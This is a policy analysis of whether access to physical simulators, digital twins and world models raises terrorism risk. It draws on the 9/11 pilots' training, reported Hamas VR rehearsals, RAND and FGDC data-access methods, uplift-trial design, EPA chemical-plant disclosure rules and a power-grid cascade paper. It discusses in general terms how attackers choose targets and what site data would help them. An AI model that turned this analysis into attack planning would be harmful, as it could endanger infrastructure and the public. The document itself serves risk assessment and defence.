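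The first simulators used in the 9/11 plot were computer games. In December 1999, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had proposed the plot to al-Qaeda's leaders, taught three recruits in Karachi for a week or two. According to the 9/11 Commission, he had gathered flight-simulator software, aviation magazines, airline timetables, American telephone directories and some films, and the recruits used the games partly to become familiar with aircraft.

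The games may have taught the three recruits something about aircraft, but none of them piloted a plane on September 11. Two never took part in the attack. The third, Nawaf al Hazmi, went to California and took a few short flying lessons with another recruit. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Outline of the 9/11 Plot*, a preliminary staff paper, their instructors recalled that the pair wanted to fly jets and did not realise they had to start on small planes. Hazmi gave up flying and took part in the attack as a non-pilot hijacker.

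The four pilots used professional simulators as part of a much longer course of training. Mohamed Atta and Marwan al Shehhi began lessons in Florida in the summer of 2000, passed the private pilot's test by mid-August and received commercial licences in December. They started on a simulator for large jets only after that. Ziad Jarrah began simulator training at another Florida centre around the same time. Hani Hanjour, the fourth pilot, had held a commercial certificate since 1999 and trained on a Boeing 737 simulator in Arizona in early 2001.

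The simulator gave these men a substitute for practice at the controls of a real airliner, which a private student could hardly get. They had already taken lessons in real aircraft. After the simulator training, all four travelled across the United States as passengers to observe real flights, and Jarrah and Hanjour made further practice flights in small planes.

Hanjour's simulator instructor found his work well below standard and advised him to stop, but he finished the initial course. Months later, another instructor refused to fly a demanding route with him again because he flew so poorly. Hanjour still piloted one of the four hijacked planes into its target. An attack may need only a small part of a profession's skills, so a simulator that could never qualify an airline pilot might still be good enough for an attacker.

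The pilots' licences, schools and instructors can be checked against ordinary records. The account of Karachi is less certain because it relies heavily on what captured al-Qaeda members said under interrogation, and the Commission's staff worked from written reports without questioning them directly. The Commission also recorded what training the pilots had but did not estimate how they would have performed without simulators, so the evidence shows that they used simulators but not how much the simulators helped them.

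### Virtual copies of real places

Before its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Hamas reportedly held rehearsals close to those that Elson, Doctor and Hunter had imagined. According to the Israeli military correspondent Doron Kadosh, quoted in JNS's *Hamas followed 100000 IDF soldiers online before Oct 7 attacks*, the group bought 3D simulation software and used it to build full-scale virtual models of military bases, in which its fighters rehearsed with virtual-reality headsets.

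Hamas reportedly worked out the layouts by comparing photographs and videos that Israeli soldiers had posted online. All Israel News adds that it used false accounts to get into private social media groups. The Jerusalem Post quotes a senior officer as saying of the group's models, "We did not imagine how accurate they were." These outlets appear to draw on the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence. The use of headsets is less well established than the September 11 pilots' training.

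If the report is right, the rehearsals needed correct layouts, which the soldiers themselves had supplied, but not AI or an accurate simulation of any physical event. Restricting the software would probably have achieved little, because many ordinary programs for architects and game designers can display a building. Stricter rules about photographs taken on bases might have denied Hamas the layouts, which would have been harder to replace than the software.

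Hamas also kept rehearsing physically. The Times of Israel's *Hamas led Israel to believe it planned attacks in West Bank* describes a video, posted on 12 September 2023, in which fighters broke through a replica of the border gate and moved through a full-scale copy of an Israeli town, firing live ammunition. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that one team of journalists traced four major exercises, the first in December 2020 and the last one 25 days before the attack. A fighter can learn from a headset where a corridor leads, but the headset can't reproduce the noise, weight and confusion of many armed people moving together.

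Defenders can see physical rehearsals, and rehearsing in a virtual-reality headset removes that warning sign. The sign does not always prevent an attack, however. Hamas published videos of its exercises before October 7, and the attack still succeeded. Losing sight of a rehearsal matters most where somebody would have understood it and acted.

Current world models would make unreliable copies of real places, and a route learned in a corridor the model invented could be worse than no route at all. A tool that turned a few photographs into a correct floor plan would be more useful to an attacker, because it would do much of the modelling work. To test for this, a reviewer could give the tool pictures of a building whose plan is known and measure how far its walls and doors are out of place. This test is much easier to run than a test of structural collapse, and it is directly relevant to rehearsing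 an attack.

Many attackers don't need a virtual copy because they live near their target. In a 2008 article for the US National Institute of Justice, the criminologist Brent Smith reported that nearly half of the terrorists in a study of American cases lived within 30 miles of the places they attacked. Someone that close can visit a public building in person. A virtual copy would be more useful to an attacker who lives far away or whose target is closed to visitors.

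While planning the September 11 attacks, Atta considered targeting a nuclear facility, but the other pilots disliked the idea, according to a fellow plotter whose account the 9/11 Commission reports. The airspace was restricted, so they could not have flown over the site beforehand, and they thought a plane was more likely to be shot down there. The senior leaders had not approved the target, which also lacked symbolic value. An accurate virtual copy of the site might have made up for the lack of reconnaissance flights, but it would not have solved the other problems.

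### How attackers choose targets and methods

A simulator that ranks targets by physical damage is useful only to an attacker who chooses targets on that basis. The 9/11 Commission found that Osama bin Laden and two associates drew up the first list of targets for September 11 in the spring of 1999. They wanted places that stood for American political, military and economic power, so a comparison of structural weaknesses would not have helped them choose.

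An armed force trying to cut off an opponent's electricity would want to know which failures would cause the most disruption. So might a criminal group seeking the longest possible outage to extort money. It helps if reviewers of a tool that compares the effects of many failures name the kind of attacker they are concerned about, since "terrorists" in general may have little use for the ranking.

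The September 11 planners also simplified their plan. Mohammed's original proposal involved ten hijacked aircraft, and al-Qaeda's leaders were sceptical of its scale and complexity. A later version had a second part in East Asia, which bin Laden cancelled in the spring of 2000, apparently because it would have been too hard to coordinate with the attack in the United States.

This preference for manageable plans could make simulators either less or more useful to attackers. Attackers who have a simple method may not want an elaborate digital model. But planners who abandon an idea because they can't coordinate it might return to it if a simulator let them practise the timing. One plot isn't enough evidence to tell which effect is larger, and this one was unusual because it had money, training camps and more than two years of preparation after the leaders approved it. Most people planning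 violence alone have no comparable organisation to rehearse.

### AI in recent plots

Attackers have begun to use AI, but the best-known American cases involve chatbots rather than simulators. On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and police said he had consulted ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had provided information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. That June, US investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs a month earlier had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

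According to what the authorities disclosed, the men in these two cases asked for information and did not simulate a physical event. The cases show that people planning violence will try a popular AI tool when it is convenient. They are weaker evidence about simulators, which until recently took far more effort to use than typing a question. Systems like GS-Agent reduce that difference by letting users request a simulation in a typed sentence.

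Neither case shows what the attacker would have done without the chatbot. Similarly, a search history can show that someone looked for information, but investigators need other evidence, such as a change of plan soon afterwards, to say that what they found made a difference.

### Predicting damage and training machines

The most far-reaching uses claimed for world models are still conjectural. In *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tran (2026) argues that few developers have been able to produce credible simulations because doing so required physical access to test the real system and years of expertise to build the software. A robust world model might lower both barriers by learning how physical systems generally behave. It could simulate structural failures and failures that spread through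 connected systems, with data and computing power becoming the main constraints.

Tran expects less capable states to benefit most, since they could develop advanced weapons without the test records that established powers have built up. But Tran also accepts that empirical validation would still be necessary, which considerably weakens the argument. A state without a test range could produce thousands of predictions and have no way to tell which were right. It would be exposed to the false readiness that Zhang and colleagues describe. World models also have not yet been shown to predict structural failure.

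Tran argues that breaking into a plant's control system is often easier than understanding the plant well enough to cause a particular physical effect. Gaining that understanding has sometimes taken a state years. A world model trained on data from industrial processes might supply some of it, mostly in industries whose physics is well known, but the attacker would still need to study the individual plant.

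The obstacle for an attacker is the training data. As Tran points out elsewhere in the primer, industrial companies hold sensor records that leading AI laboratories cannot replicate and that no amount of computing power can replace. An attacker would have to steal comparable data or gain access to a model already trained on them. A company could keep its sensor records secret and still sell a model that reveals how its plants respond. Anyone reviewing an industrial world model should therefore find out whose data it was trained on and whether customers can query it about plants they don't own.

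Training autonomous machines is the conjectural use with the most technical progress behind it. Google DeepMind trained an agent called SIMA 2 on commercial video games, then placed it in new worlds generated by Genie 3, where it could navigate and follow instructions. Tran sees this as a step towards training agents in an unlimited supply of generated environments. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model that predicts compressed descriptions of a scene instead of images, learned mainly from video. With only 62 hours of additional robot data, it could plan how to handle unfamiliar objects.

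The security concern is that skills like these will move from virtual characters and robot arms to vehicles and drones. Tran thinks a drone with a world model could find its way using its own sensors when an opponent jams satellite navigation. Zhang and colleagues expect cheaper autonomous systems to let countries and groups with fewer resources gain military advantages.

They also give reasons to think this will take time. Of the types of world model they distinguish, those that choose actions are the least mature, and most robot demonstrations are short, narrow tasks in a laboratory. The scarcest training data are records of what a machine did and what happened next. Developers can't collect these from the web and have to operate real machines instead. A small group would therefore depend on a model or dataset released by a company, a university or a government, so it is as important to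 review the release of these records as the release of the model.

Evidence for any of the conjectural uses would have to come from an actual plot. Simulation files on a suspect's computer would be some evidence, but plotters collect plenty of material they never use. Messages or drafts showing that the suspect changed the target, timing or method after seeing the simulator's predictions would be stronger evidence.

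## Estimating what access would add to the risk

Reviewers deciding on access rarely have an actual plot to examine, so they have to estimate the added risk. That estimate depends on how much an attacker could do without the tool, which people often misjudge. Security staff may assume an attacker otherwise knows nothing, which makes any useful tool look dangerous. Developers may answer that the information is already public, overlooking the difference between having old maps and having a program that turns them into a forecast in ten minutes.

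A fair comparison with free substitutes includes the time and skill an attacker would need to use them, and the risk of being discovered while doing so. If a new service gives in an afternoon an answer that an engineer would need six months to get from a free flood simulator, the service adds to the risk, even if every fact behind the answer was already public.

### How RAND judged public maps

After September 11, US agencies took many maps and datasets offline, often hurriedly and with little guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a US defence mapping agency, asked the research organisation RAND whether such material helped attackers. The resulting report, *Mapping the Risks* (2004) by John Baker, Beth Lachman and colleagues, is the fullest worked example of estimating how much access to information about infrastructure adds to the risk.

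Part of the team studied what information attackers would need by working through hypothetical attacks on an infrastructure facility, a military base and a crowded cultural site. Attackers could find plenty of public information to help them choose a target, but planning the details would require current knowledge of a site's interior and security, which was scarce. The team also distinguished essential information from information that would only be useful.

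Other researchers studied the supply of public geographic data by searching more than 5,000 federal websites, where they found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that published it. They picked the 629 datasets most likely to be sensitive, then ranked each one by how useful it would be to an attacker and how easily someone could find the same information elsewhere.

| Test | Datasets that passed | Share of the 629 |
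|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant at first glance | 493 | 78% |
| Potentially useful, given what attackers need | 36 | 6% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

Mapping specialists made the first-glance estimate before talking to the colleagues who studied attackers. The number fell from 493 to 36 after the two groups talked, which suggests that people who know a dataset well can still be poor judges of its danger. The shares probably overstate the problem for federal data as a whole, since the team deliberately chose the most suspicious datasets.

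To test whether the federal information was unique, the team searched more than 2,000 non-federal websites and found over 300 alternative sources. One federal page gave the position of an offshore oil platform, as did commercial nautical charts and a county map. The platform also appeared in a scuba-diving magazine, a geology group's photographs and an episode of a television drama.

Agencies had already withdrawn or locked 39 of the datasets, including all four in the third row of the table. By RAND's ranking, those four mattered most, and restricting the other 35 protected little. The team could not examine two of the four because they were password-protected, so the rankings of those two are less certain.

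The datasets most like simulators were those the team called analytic tools, which let a user compare sites or combine several kinds of data. They made up about 40% of the 70 datasets that ranked above the bottom levels. The team thought such tools might help an attacker choose a target more efficiently, though a user could reproduce most of them with some simple analysis. That is less reassuring for simulators, because few people can reproduce a flood calculation by hand.

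The method has two weaknesses for this purpose. The rankings were expert opinion, and nobody tested whether people with a dataset planned any better than people without it. The study also left out sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources, which is what a simulator does. A terrain survey and a dam's dimensions may both be public, but neither shows when water would reach a town. A reviewer who borrows RAND's method should apply it to the simulator's answers as well as its input data.

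RAND also found that attackers who lack information can switch to another target or method, and will often settle for a good-enough result. Withholding a simulator may therefore redirect an attack instead of preventing it, so the reviewer should count only the harm that restriction would prevent.

### The 2005 decision sequence

The Federal Geographic Data Committee (FGDC), which coordinates mapping data across US agencies, drew on the RAND study for its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005), a fourteen-step procedure for data owners. The steps cover datasets, but they work for simulators with some changes.

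A hypothetical county owns a dam and wants to put a digital twin of the valley online. It built the twin from a free flood code, a national terrain survey, its own measurements of the dam and live records of how staff operate the gates.

| Steps | Question or instruction | The county's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Did your organisation originate the data? If not, follow the originator's instructions. | Yes for the twin, the measurements and the gate records. No for the code and the terrain survey, which come with no restrictions. |
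| 3 | Document each decision. | The county records who judged each point and why. |
| 4 | Are the data useful for choosing a target, or for planning or carrying out an attack? | Dam-failure forecasts: possibly. Live gate records: yes. |
| 5 | Is the information unique to these data? | Forecasts: partly, since an expert could make a rougher version. Gate records: yes. |
| 6 | Do the security costs outweigh the benefits to society of releasing the data? | Forecasts: no, because residents need them to plan an evacuation. Gate records: yes. |
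| 8–10 | Would changing the data reduce the risk and still serve the public? If so, and if you have the authority, change them and review them again. | Yes. The public version uses typical seasonal gate settings. |
| 11–12 | Do you have the authority to restrict the data, or will someone grant it? | Emergency services need the unchanged twin, and the county's lawyers confirm that it may limit access to that version. |
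| 13 | How far should the restrictions go? | Dam staff and emergency services may use the live records but may not pass them on. |

A "no" at step 4, 5 or 6 leads to step 7, where the owner concludes that restriction isn't justified. If nobody can authorise a restriction, the owner ends at step 14 and has to leave the data as they are.

At step 4, FGDC is concerned with specific, current information, such as security arrangements or one system's dependence on another, and does not treat a facility's existence or general layout as sensitive. It also warns owners against assuming that expensive or accurate data must be valuable to an adversary, since cheap, rough or old data may be enough. A simulator's low accuracy score therefore cannot decide step 4 by itself.

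Step 5 concerns the information, which may be available elsewhere even when the dataset is unique. The county's twin is the only one of its valley, but a published flood map might already give the same depths. When several owners hold similar information, each can conclude that its own release adds nothing because the others have it too, even though together they could keep the information scarce. FGDC suggests that they consult one another, because safeguards work only if all the owners adopt similar ones.

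If a developer compares each new version of a simulator only with the last one, ten small increases in risk can each be judged acceptable and still add up to a large one. A reviewer can avoid this by also comparing the new version with what was available several years earlier.

At step 10, FGDC allows owners to blur, average or remove sensitive details but tells them not to plant false information. That rule matters even more for a simulator, because if the county secretly altered flood depths to mislead attackers, the false depths could send evacuees down the wrong road.

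The guidelines advise owners to consult police, emergency managers and facility operators, but caution that these advisers may overestimate the risk and overlook other sources of the same information. Owners should therefore show them what is already public before asking their opinion. Owners also need to seek out the people who use the data, because the benefits are often spread among outsiders the owner has never met.

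### A break-even calculation

Step 6 asks whether the costs outweigh the benefits without saying how to compare them. A simple rule is to restrict access when the expected harm prevented exceeds the benefit lost. Substitutes affect both sides of that comparison, because legitimate users may have them too. In symbols, restriction pays if

$$(1-s)\,\Delta p\,H \;>\; (1-u)\,B + C$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much open access would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack if attackers had no substitute, $H$ is the harm such an attack would do, and $s$ is the share of the attackers' gain that they could get elsewhere. The yearly benefit of open access is $B$, the share of it that legitimate users could keep under the restriction is $u$, and the yearly cost of running the restriction is $C$.

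The figures in the next table are invented. In this example, an attack would do $2 billion of harm and open access would raise its yearly chance by 5 in 10,000, so the added expected harm is $1 million a year. Open access would bring $600,000 a year in benefits, and the restriction would cost $50,000 a year to run.

| Situation | Harm prevented per year | Benefit lost plus running cost | Result |
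|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a substitute | $1,000,000 | $650,000 | Restrict |
| Attackers can get 90% of their gain elsewhere; legitimate users have no substitute | $100,000 | $650,000 | Leave open |
| Both can get 90% elsewhere | $100,000 | $110,000 | Leave open, narrowly |
| Attackers have no substitute; legitimate users keep 90% of the benefit through approved access | $1,000,000 | $110,000 | Restrict |

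An attacker with no other source would gain the same from the tool in all four rows. The answer changes because the available substitutes differ. The second row could describe a free code that gives rough results, which may be enough for an attacker but not for an engineer who has to certify an evacuation route. In the fourth row, the restricted item might be site data that emergency services can request from the owner but a stranger can't.

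Nobody knows $\Delta p$ for a real simulator, so it is more useful to turn the rule round and ask how large the increase would have to be:

$$\Delta p^{*} = \frac{(1-u)\,B + C}{(1-s)\,H}$$

The threshold is 3.25 in 10,000 a year in the first row, about 1 in 300 in the second, and roughly 1 in 18,000 in the fourth. Experts who disagree about the true figure might still agree that a simulator is very unlikely to raise the yearly chance of an attack on one dam by 1 in 300. When the threshold falls within the range they dispute, they at least learn which assumption to investigate.

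The monetary value of the benefit is also hard to estimate. RAND looked for studies of what public access to geographic data is worth and found little. The closest studies examined what agencies gained from mapping software. An analysis of 62 US federal cases put the benefits at 1.2 to 5.6 times the costs, but counted only savings on work the agencies already did. That method would leave out the value of an evacuation plan that nobody could have drawn up before. A reviewer who counts only benefits with a monetary value will therefore tend to restrict access too much.

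### Measuring the difference a tool makes

An uplift study can replace some of this guesswork with measurement. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a tool, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a new tool may already be more skilled or determined.

Organisations do not agree on what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some use the word for any improvement in human performance with AI, the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for help given to people attempting harm, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. A reviewer told that a tool gives "no uplift" should ask who used it, for what, and what the comparison group had.

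Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a large trial of this type. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The tasks together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants received safety training and a list of goals, and had to work out the methods alone.

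Both groups could search the internet. The 77 people in one group could also use leading mid-2025 chatbots with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the 76 people in the other group. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. When the team later pooled the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots could do anything from moderately reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

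The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. The data on partial progress are more informative. People with chatbots were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which suggests that the chatbots helped, but rarely enough for people to complete the tasks.

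Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach laboratory technique better than text. A simulator's main strength is showing people what happens, so its effect may not be equally small.

Researchers disagree about what such studies should aim for. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims of cause and effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense here and that researchers should describe how a tool changes people's behaviour, partly because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But someone deciding on access often does need one, and a description alone cannot show whether $\Delta p$ is above a threshold. Descriptions are better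 at showing which step a tool made easier, and so which feature to control.

### A safe trial for simulators

No one appears to have published an uplift trial of a physical simulator. The shortage extends beyond this field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 experts, quotes one as saying that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". The closest studies are in aviation, and compare how many hours student pilots need in a real aircraft with and without earlier simulator practice. They measure ordinary training, but the same design would suit a study of misuse.

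A trial doesn't need a dangerous task. It needs a harmless one that calls for the same kind of help, and different tasks suit different concerns:

- **Learning a place:** participants study a temporary set of rooms, then look for hidden objects in it. Researchers count the wrong turns.
- **Choosing among options:** participants rank eight layouts of a small water channel by how soon water will reach a marker, and researchers then run the water.
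- **Predicting consequences:** participants forecast how far several balsa-wood bridges will sag under a given weight.
- **Training a machine:** participants prepare a toy-sized wheeled robot to cross an obstacle course that it has never seen.

Every participant in a simulator trial, including the comparison group, should have the internet, a chatbot and the best free simulation code, because withholding tools that any attacker could download would exaggerate the added risk. Hong and colleagues had to keep chatbots from their comparison group because they were testing chatbots.

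The trial should also vary the site data, because an owner can release the tool and withhold the data. That makes four groups. Suppose, to invent a result, that these shares of each group succeed:

| | Without site data | With site data |
|---|---|---|
| Free tools only | 10% | 20% |
| Free tools plus the new simulator | 15% | 60% |

Here the simulator adds 5 percentage points for people without the data and 40 for people who have them. The owner could avoid most of the added risk by releasing the software but protecting the data. A trial with only two groups, both holding the data, would have made the software seem responsible for all of the added risk.

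Task difficulty determines how many people a trial needs. For the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number in each group is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{q_0(1-q_0) + q_1(1-q_1)}{(q_1-q_0)^2}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the success rates without and with the tool. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group, whereas a rise from 40% to 80% takes about 20. A pilot run can show whether a task is too hard, and scoring people by time or distance instead of pass or fail gets more information from each participant.

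The simulator's version should stay fixed during the trial. In the laboratory study, participants gained access to newly released models in August, near the end of the eight weeks, so its result reflects a mixture of older and newer models. Researchers also need to check that the comparison group follows the rules. Four of the 76 people without chatbots admitted to occasionally using AI for study, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

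### From a trial to an estimate of risk

A trial measures how well people do a task. The chance of an attack also depends on how many people attempt one, and serious attacks are too rare for any experiment to count. If $N$ is the expected number of attempts in a year and $q$ the chance that each succeeds, then for rare events

$$\Delta p \approx N_1 q_1 - N_0 q_0$$

with the subscript 1 for a world with open access and 0 for one without it. A trial gives evidence about the ratio of $q_1$ to $q_0$, and only for the stand-in task. It gives none about $N$, which access could raise by making an attack seem feasible to someone who would otherwise have dropped the idea.

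Even a good trial may therefore not settle the decision. Suppose a simulator trial found the same effect as the laboratory study, the yearly chance of a successful attack without access is 1 in 10,000, and the number of attempts stays the same. A 1.4-fold improvement would add 0.4 in 10,000 to that chance. This is below the threshold of 0.55 in 10,000 in the last row of the break-even table, so the simulator should stay open. At the top of the trial's range, a 2.62-fold improvement would add 1.6 in 10,000 and justify the restriction.

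Results from beginners are weak evidence of how much a simulator would help skilled groups. Experts may gain less because they can already do the calculation, or more because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The September 11 pilots already held licences when they trained on simulators for large jets, so a trial with people who had never flown would have tested the wrong population. A reviewer worried about an organised group should recruit engineers or experienced operators for the trial. The result will still underestimate the worst case if the real group has more time, money or practice than the participants.

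Tools also improve after the test. The chatbots in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Developments that should prompt a new trial of a simulator include a better physics engine, an AI agent that can set up the runs, and the release of detailed site data by somebody else. The added risk can also fall. If another developer publishes an equally good simulator for free, attackers can use that instead, and a restriction that was once worthwhile may keep burdening engineers while preventing almost no harm.

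## How simulations of infrastructure failure were released or withheld

US authorities have decided who may see simulations of disasters at chemical plants, on the power grid, downstream of dams and in a burning skyscraper. In each case they restricted the results or the underlying data, but not the simulation software. This worked best for data that nobody else could easily reproduce.

### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

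In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people. Several large accidents in the United States followed, and in 1990 Congress required plants that handle large quantities of the most dangerous chemicals to estimate how an accidental release would affect people nearby. This off-site consequence analysis covers one or more hypothetical accidents, including a worst case. It gives the distance the chemical could spread and the number of people who live within it, but not the likelihood of the accident. The plant sends the analysis to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as part of a risk management plan, which the 1990 law opened to the public.

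EPA relied partly on neighbours and local officials who saw the figures to press plants for safety improvements, rather than ordering the plants to install particular equipment. It intended to put the plans of about 15,000 plants online in a searchable database. The Federal Bureau of Investigation objected that people anywhere in the world could search it anonymously for a target, according to EPA and the Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the joint rule that later settled the matter.

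EPA responded by posting the plans without the consequence figures. But anyone could still have requested the full electronic database under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999 Congress blocked such requests for at least a year with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The act also gave the president a year to write lasting rules, after assessing how much internet posting would raise the risk of attacks and how much disclosure would encourage plants to prevent accidents.

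The Justice Department studied the risk of attack, and EPA studied the benefit of disclosure. Their April 2000 reports supported opposite conclusions. The Department of Justice (2000) warned that the database would provide "one-stop shopping" for terrorists comparing plants. It worried most about anonymity, because people who have to appear in person and give a name are less likely to be collecting the figures for a crime, and it saw no way to monitor readers on the internet.

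EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000) began with the roughly 1,900 serious accidents that plants subject to the programme reported between mid-1994 and mid-1999. These accidents killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or take shelter.

To estimate what publicity could achieve, EPA looked at the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of factories' routine emissions. Reported emissions had fallen by 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose by 28%, and plants that the press had named as the worst polluters had made larger cuts than the rest. Some critics replied that economics and regulation explained most of the fall. The comparison between plants is also imperfect, because plants picked for very high emissions tend to drift back towards the average anyway. Better evidence came from plants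 with fairly low emissions, which also made larger cuts if they had received bad press.

EPA also found that people rarely request paper records. Local emergency committees held information on about 560,000 sites and received about 3,500 requests a year, about one per committee. Scorecard, a website that ranked factories and explained their emissions, drew more than half a million page views a month. If residents will read figures online but won't go to an office for them, offering the figures only in a reading room loses most of the benefit of disclosure, even though they remain legally public.

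The agencies' reports also differed on how hard it would be for an attacker to calculate the figures independently. EPA's assessment said that skilled and motivated people could do so "with relative ease" using widely available models, but that the general public was unlikely to try. The joint rule said it would take "significant effort and know-how" and that outsiders' results were often wrong. If the assessment was right, secrecy mainly kept the figures from residents, since someone planning a mass killing would be motivated enough to calculate them. Secrecy was more useful if the joint rule was right, because it also denied attackers reliable figures for thousands of plants in a form they could sort and compare.

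A small trial could have narrowed this disagreement. The government already had the plants' own figures, so it could have asked engineers to estimate those figures from public sources, then measured how long the work took and how accurate the estimates were. The agencies said they had too little time and data to quantify either the risk or the benefit.

As a compromise, they proposed at least 50 federal reading rooms. A visitor could read the figures for up to ten plants a month and take notes, but could not copy or remove the documents. Anyone could also enter an address online to learn whether a release from at least one plant might reach it. The final rule of August 2000 kept both measures. According to EPA, the government opened 55 reading rooms.

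In defending this choice, EPA and the Department of Justice admitted that they could not compare the lives disclosure might save with the deaths it might cause. They leaned towards caution because a deliberate release would probably do more harm than an accidental one, and because the danger from posting the figures would begin at once, while plants would take time to become safer.

People objected to the rule from both sides. One critic pointed out that the government was weighing real accidents against a kind of attack that had never succeeded in the United States. The agencies replied that police had recently stopped two plots. Another critic argued that baseball schedules and stadium capacities would help a terrorist just as much. The agencies answered that a stadium is only a place where people gather, whereas an attacker could turn a chemical plant into a weapon. The Competitive Enterprise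 Institute complained in *Proposed EPA Rule Would Assist Terrorists* (2000) that the rule was too loose, because activists would probably post the information online. The agencies thought handwritten notes were less dangerous because compiling them would take a lot of work and readers would trust them less than a government document.

The restriction protected the full collection of consequence figures better than individual figures. Many companies had put such figures in their plan summaries, which were already online. Some had included everything and others almost nothing, so an attacker could look up certain plants but could not rank them all.

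Secrecy also affected people whom Congress had meant to exempt. The 1999 law let state and local officials see the figures and discuss them with the public, and it punished only wilful disclosure. But EPA reported within a year that many officials refused to obtain or discuss the figures because they feared releasing something by accident.

### The dispute over chemical data since 2024

On 1 March 2024 EPA launched an online tool that showed much of the rest of the plans, including accident records and the chemicals on each site. EPA took it down in April 2025. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025), a group of environmental and health organisations, then pointed out that the tool had not contained the consequence figures or any rankings based on them. Environmental Health News reported in *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* that the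 tool covered nearly 12,000 plants and that chemical industry groups had asked for its removal on security grounds.

The same argument has been made about the rules on what plants must disclose to people nearby. A 2024 regulation gave people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant wider access to information about it (Jones Day, *The Future of EPA's Risk Management Program May Be Found in History*, 2025). When EPA (2025) announced that it would reconsider the regulation, its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the previous administration had ignored the advice of national security experts.

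EPA proposed a replacement in February 2026, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the draft would again give the public an online tool without the consequence figures. EDGI (2026), a network of researchers who track federal environmental data, objected in May that EPA had not substantiated its security argument and that taking the tool offline had made the proposal harder for the public to judge. In June EPA still listed the rule as proposed.

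In 2000 the Justice Department and EPA agreed that most of a plan could go online and that only the consequence figures needed protection. The 2025 removal covered much more than those figures, and the 2026 proposal would move back towards the 2000 position. Reading rooms are still the public's main way to see the full consequence figures, 26 years after a law initially suspended access for a year.

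### An alarming paper about the power grid

Wang Jianwei, a graduate student at Dalian University of Technology in China, published *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid* with Rong Lili in the journal *Safety Science* in 2009. The study used real data on how the grid is connected. IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher details vulnerability of West Coast power grid* reported that year that the data were public and covered the western grid, and that the US Department of Homeland Security was looking at the work.

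These network models represent a grid as points joined by lines. Each point carries a load and has a limit. The modeller removes one point and shifts its load to nearby points, and any point that now exceeds its limit also fails. The program repeats this until nothing more fails, then counts the losses.

On 10 March 2010, military strategist Larry Wortzel warned the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the paper explained how an attack on one small part of the grid could black out the entire country. The Benton Institute's *Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in US* summarises the *New York Times* report on the testimony and on Wang's surprise at it. According to Security Magazine, Wang said he had been looking for ways to make grids more stable. Slashdot's *Chinese Researcher Says US Power Grid Is Vulnerable, Strategist Overreacts* quotes him explaining that researchers in the field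 usually say "attack" when exploring what would happen.

Wortzel's description went further than the model could support. The western grid has only limited links to the eastern and Texan grids, so a collapse there would not simply spread across the country. The method also leaves out much of what determines a blackout. When a line fails, its power does not simply move to the neighbours. It redistributes itself over every available path according to the electrical properties of the lines. For two parallel lines, a standard approximation is

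$$\frac{f_1}{f_2} = \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

where $f$ is the power on each line and $x$ its reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. If one line has twice the reactance of the other, it carries half as much power, although the two look identical on a map of connections. A failure can therefore overload a line far away and leave the nearest one untouched.

In *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information About Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* (2010), Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack simulated failures in parts of the eastern US grid. They compared measures based only on the grid's connections with the size of the blackout in a model that calculates electrical flow. The two were loosely related on average, but the connection-based measures could be misleading about where individual failures would do the most damage. A utility that relied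 on them might protect the wrong equipment, and an attacker might misjudge a target.

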